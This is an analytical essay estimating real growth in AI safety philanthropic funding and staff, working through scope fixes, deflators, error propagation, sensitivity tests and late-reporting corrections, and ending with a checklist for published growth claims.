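Both the share test and the fixed-work test start from a growth figure. The estimate below applies each adjustment in turn to philanthropic funding for 2024 to 2026 and staff for 2022 to 2025. It keeps the funding and staff growth rates separate because they cover different years, so their average would not describe any real period. The second funding year has its own column because it relies on forecasts.

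### Four funders over three years

The 2023 overview's total for 2024 ($111.2 million) and Manifund's total for 2025 ($566 million) cover different funders, so the fivefold difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth. Four funders have usable figures for all three years, and they account for 89% of Manifund's 2025 total.

| Funder, $ million committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast |
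|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168.0 | 351.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 30.0 | 60.0 | 200.0 |
| SFF, AI share only | 35.3 | 30.1 | 55.0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | 5.4 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **238.7** | **442.3** | **1,259.0** |

Longview's 2024 figure is an upper limit, because Manifund reports that Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 amount. The true growth is therefore slightly higher than the table shows.

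The SFF row shows each year's total multiplied by 86%, the AI share in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. That analysis used a brief look at their websites to sort the 89 organisations SFF recommended in 2025. The estimate assumes the same share for 2024 and 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund stays in the sample although it has closed, because dropping a shrinking fund would make the sample appear to grow faster.

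### Funding, one step at a time

Each number in the table is a growth factor, so 1.85 means growth of 85%.

| Step | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026, forecast | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw total | 5.09 | 3.27 | Published totals are comparable (they aren't) |
| Fixed scope | 1.85 | 2.85 | Same four funders; constant AI share at SFF |
| Duplicates removed | 1.87 | 2.79 | Coefficient supplied half the Long-Term Future Fund's money; its 2026 total includes Moskovitz's gifts through SFF |
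| Multi-year grants spread | 1.85 | 2.47 | Recipients spend half in the year of commitment and half in the next |
| Prices adjusted | 1.68 | 2.25 | Research costs rise 10% a year |
| Per FTE | 1.23 | No 2026 staff count | Staff grew 37% in 2025, the average for 2022 to 2025 |
| Relative to a denominator | 0.49 | 1.40 | Anthropic's operating costs in the first column; four technology companies' capital spending in the second |

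The last row uses spending before the price adjustment, to match the denominators. The two results in that row can't be compared because their denominators are different.

Using the same funders in both years makes by far the largest correction in the first column. After that, removing duplicates and spreading grants hardly change the result. Spreading matters more in the second column because commitments are accelerating.

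Spreading commitments over time also requires a figure for 2023, since some of that year's commitments paid for work in 2024. Coefficient's series doesn't go back that far. The overview gives $46 million for 2023, which is probably too low. Scaling that up by the ratio between the two sources in 2024 gives $121 million, which is probably too high because late publication affected 2024 more. The estimate uses $84 million, roughly the midpoint. It also assumes that Longview's giving doubled in 2024, as it did in 2025.

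### Staff from 2022 to 2025

The staff estimate needs no deflator, but it does need a fixed scope and a correction for groups that the first count missed.

| Step | 2022 | 2025 | Growth factor over three years | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 400 | 1,100 | 2.75 | 40% |
| Fixed scope | 269 | 1,014 | 3.77 | 56% |
| Older groups added at half their 2025 size | 393 | 1,014 | 2.58 | 37% |
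| Older groups added at their full 2025 size | 517 | 1,014 | 1.96 | 25% |

Keeping the scope constant means removing the "Other" rows from 2022 and advocacy groups from both years. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 248 FTE at organisations that existed in 2022 but weren't on the earlier list. Their size in 2022 is unknown, so the last two rows use two different assumptions about it. The 37% figure is a reasonable central estimate, with 25% and 56% as the limits.

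The final rate is close to the published 40% because some corrections raise it and others lower it by similar amounts. That agreement is luck, so skipping the corrections next time would be a mistake.

### Undercounts that cancel and undercounts that don't

An incomplete source can still give the right growth rate. If it always captures half of all spending, a true rise from $200 million to $300 million appears as a rise from $100 million to $150 million, and both are 50%. The trouble starts when coverage, the share of the field that a source captures, changes:

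measured growth factor = true growth factor × (coverage at the end / coverage at the start)

Suppose true spending stays at $200 million while a database improves its coverage from 50% to 70%. The recorded total rises from $100 million to $140 million, so the database shows 40% growth even though spending hasn't changed.

The same formula shows how much coverage would have had to change if there had been no real growth. For the four funders' commitments to have been flat between 2024 and 2025, coverage would have had to rise by a factor of 1.87, for example from 50% to 94%. That is very unlikely, because most of the money is in Coefficient's own series, and Coefficient describes both years in the same words. For staffing to have been flat, the 2022 list would have had to include only 27% of the people in scope, even if the 2025 list included everyone. McAleese's first list did miss many groups,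 but probably not enough to make its coverage that low.

Longview is an example of how changing coverage can affect a forecast. In its July 2026 edition, Manifund described the $266 million on Longview's website as Longview's total for AI risk since 2018. The same total had been $89 million at the end of 2025. But Longview directed over $60 million in 2025 and perhaps close to $30 million in 2024, which would leave almost nothing for 2018 through 2023. The $89 million was therefore probably out of date or narrower in scope, and some of the increase may be older giving that Longview added late. Manifund's original forecast for 2026 counted the whole increase as new money.

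### Combining independent uncertainties

Growth factors multiply, so their errors should be expressed as factors too. An uncertainty of 1.5 means that the true value could be 1.5 times higher or 1.5 times lower. If several such errors are independent, they combine through their logarithms:

combined factor = exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)² + (ln c)²))

For factors of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.1, the squared natural logarithms are 0.164, 0.113 and 0.009. They add up to 0.287, the square root of which is 0.535, and the exponential of that gives a combined factor of about 1.7. Multiplying the three factors directly would give 2.3, which assumes every error is at its worst and in the same direction.

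The largest error contributes the most to the combined error. Eliminating the error factor of 1.1 would lower the combined factor only from 1.71 to 1.69, so a researcher with a week to spare should spend it reducing the factor of 1.5.

The rule applies to quantities that are multiplied or divided. For amounts that are added, such as funders' totals, the errors combine in dollars. If Coefficient's total could be off by $50 million, Longview's by $10 million and SFF's by $5 million, the error in their sum is the square root of 2,500 + 100 + 25, or about $51 million, nearly all of it from Coefficient.

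Three errors matter for the real growth factor of 1.68 between 2024 and 2025. The sizes below are judgements, meant as rough 90% ranges:

- **Missing funders and scope, 1.2.** Macroscopic, AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences and Manifund gave about $61 million in 2025 but have no comparable 2024 figures. If they gave nothing in 2024, commitments grew by a factor of 2.13, and if they gave the same amount, by 1.69. That is an error of about 1.1 either way. The rest is an allowance for a change in what Coefficient counts.
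- **Timing, 1.1.** This covers the doubt about Coefficient's commitments in 2023.
- **Prices, 1.1.** Research costs may have risen by anything from 2.6% to 20%.

Together they make a factor of 1.25 in either direction, so real philanthropic spending grew by between 34% and 110%, with a central estimate of 68%.

Growth in real spending per FTE is less certain. The staff figure adds an error factor of perhaps 1.2, because growth in a single year can differ a good deal from a three-year average. This raises the combined factor to 1.34 and gives a range of 0.92 to 1.65. Real spending per FTE probably rose from 2024 to 2025, but a small decline is possible.

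For 2025 to 2026, forecasts are the largest source of error. If forecasts of the four funders' 2026 commitments are too high by a factor of 1.3, estimated spending that year will be too high by a factor of only 1.2, because about a quarter of it comes from commitments made in 2025. Combining that 1.2 with the same timing and price errors again gives a total error factor of 1.25, so real growth is between 1.8 and 2.8 times. This range covers only the four funders, and spending by new ones, such as the OpenAI Foundation, would be additional.

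### When errors are not independent

Two errors are related when they have a common cause. Rapid hiring, for example, tends to push up pay. If staff grew faster than the estimate assumes, research costs probably did too, and both would lower real spending per FTE. For two related errors the formula gains a term:

combined factor = exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)² + 2r × ln a × ln b))

Here r is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. Factors of 1.5 and 1.4 combine to 1.7 when r is 0, 1.9 when r is 0.5 and 2.1 when r is 1. If r is 0.5 for pay and staff, the margin on spending per FTE widens from 1.34 to 1.38.

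Funders' forecasts are also related. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains that many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. If Longview or SFF gives less than planned, some of Coefficient's grants may shrink as well, so it would be wrong to expect the shortfalls to average out.

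Correlation between the errors at the two dates has the opposite effect, because the growth factor divides one estimate by the other and the last term becomes negative. Suppose a source could be off by a factor of 1.5 in each year. If the two errors are independent, the growth factor could be off by a factor of 1.8. If their correlation is 0.9, it could be off by only 1.2. Correlated errors partly cancel, just as a constant undercount cancels completely. This is the best argument for using one source at both dates, even when a better source exists for one of them.

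### Changing one choice at a time

A sensitivity test changes one choice, keeps the others fixed and recalculates the result. Unlike the combined margin, it shows which choice a disagreement depends on. The base case here is the real growth factor of 1.68 between 2024 and 2025.

| Choice changed | Real growth factor |
|---|---|
| None | 1.68 |
| Leave the duplicates in | 1.66 |
| Count commitments instead of spending | 1.70 |
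| Research costs rise 2.6% instead of 10% | 1.80 |
| Research costs rise 20% | 1.54 |
| Coefficient committed $46 million in 2023 | 1.87 |
| Coefficient committed $121 million in 2023 | 1.52 |
| Take Coefficient's 2023 and 2024 figures from the overview | 2.32 |
| Leave out Coefficient | 1.26 |
| Leave out Coefficient and Longview | 0.90 |

Most of these choices change the size of the growth but not its direction. Research costs would have to rise more than 85% in a year to turn the growth into a real decline. Only the last row, which includes only SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, shows a decline.

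That row is unsuitable for the whole field, but the last two rows matter to some grantees. Coefficient acknowledges that Good Ventures turns down some promising work, including AI policy work by certain conservative groups. For organisations that can't get Good Ventures money, available funding grew by closer to 26%, and for those that relied on the two smaller funds, it shrank.

A much broader estimate for 2024 seems to contradict the finding of strong growth. Coefficient Giving put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, and estimated that this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies they gave $450 million to $750 million, compared with $236 million from the four funders after removing duplicates. If the 2024 total were $600 million, the middle of that range, Manifund's figure of $566 million for 2025 would be a 6%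 fall.

The fall comes from mixing two scopes. A fairer comparison starts from the $600 million and assumes that the missing $364 million stayed the same in 2025 while the four funders' commitments rose by $206 million. The total then grew 34% before any price adjustment. The missing part would have had to fall by 57% to cancel the rise, and there is no sign of that. The $600 million estimate could therefore greatly reduce the growth rate, but it is unlikely to make it negative.

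None of the staff choices reverses growth either. Even a comparison of only the organisations on both lists gives 17% a year.

Relative growth is the result most easily reversed, because whether safety appears to be catching up depends on the choice of denominator. Between 2025 and 2026, the four funders' spending grows by a factor of 1.40 relative to capital spending by the four technology companies. Relative to Anthropic's revenue, it falls to at most 0.34 times its 2025 level, because that revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was already 7.2 times the total for all of 2025.

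### The year that isn't over

The latest year needs separate treatment because grants that funders publish late make its funding look too low, while forecasts and multi-year commitments make it look too high.

Late reporting of grants affects recent years' totals far more than older ones. In July 2026, Manifund found 184 grants for 2025 in Coefficient's main AI fund, and by November the number was 189. An increase of less than 3% that long after the year ended suggests that the 2025 list is nearly complete. Over the same months, the number for 2026 rose from 46 to 75, but the totals don't distinguish new grants from ones reported late. Small funds' totals can change even faster. The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded total for 2026 more than doubled in two weeks, from $0.3 million to $0.69 million, when seven grants from the first quarter were added.

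The cleanest remedy is to compare each year's total as it stood at the same time of year. A copy of the database from November 2025 would show how much of that year's giving was listed by then. Comparing it with the November 2026 copy would give a fair growth rate, provided the funder hadn't become faster or slower at publishing. Saving monthly copies from now on would let anyone measure growth in 2027 the same way.

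Scaling part of a year to a full year works only if the pace is steady. BlueDot made about $9.14 million of grants in the first ten months of 2026, which scales to $11 million. But its larger career grants began only in May, and if grants continued at their late October pace, the year's total would exceed $13 million.

Even signed commitments can overstate a year's funding. The Resolution grant is the largest example. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million of the $160 million is a firm base. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The base also includes a small budget for regranting, so part of it may also appear in other organisations' income.

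Ambiguous wording from a funder can also lead to money being counted in the wrong year. In an August 2026 job advertisement, Astralis said it had "mobilized" more than $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million. It also aimed to make $100 million in grants in 2027. If "mobilized" means raised, Manifund's table counts money in 2026 that Astralis may not grant until 2027, and a later edition could count the same money again for that year.

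For these reasons, it is better to give an unfinished year a floor and a forecast than a single figure. Coefficient's published grants for 2026 and the three large announced ones total about $527 million, or $475 million without Resolution's conditional money. The same database shows $409 million for 2025, so growth is at least 16%. The funder's own series, with its $1 billion forecast for 2026, gives 185%. Actual growth is probably much closer to the forecast, since Coefficient said in September that it was on track. But if commitments as large as August's $352 million slipped from December into January, the 2026 total would be about $650 million and growth in the funder's series would be 85%.

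### What a growth claim should state

A reader should be able to find the following in any published claim that AI safety has grown:

- whether the figure is a total, a growth rate or a share, and the exact start and end dates
- the scope, and whether it was the same at both dates
- whether the money is commitments, disbursements or expenditure, and how the count treats multi-year grants
- which funders or organisations it covers at each date, and how it handles regranting
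- the deflator, or a statement that the figure is nominal
- for staff, whether the figure is headcount or FTE, and how the count estimates past sizes
- for a share, the denominator
- the date of the data, and which figures are forecasts
- the margin of error, and any single choice that would reverse the result
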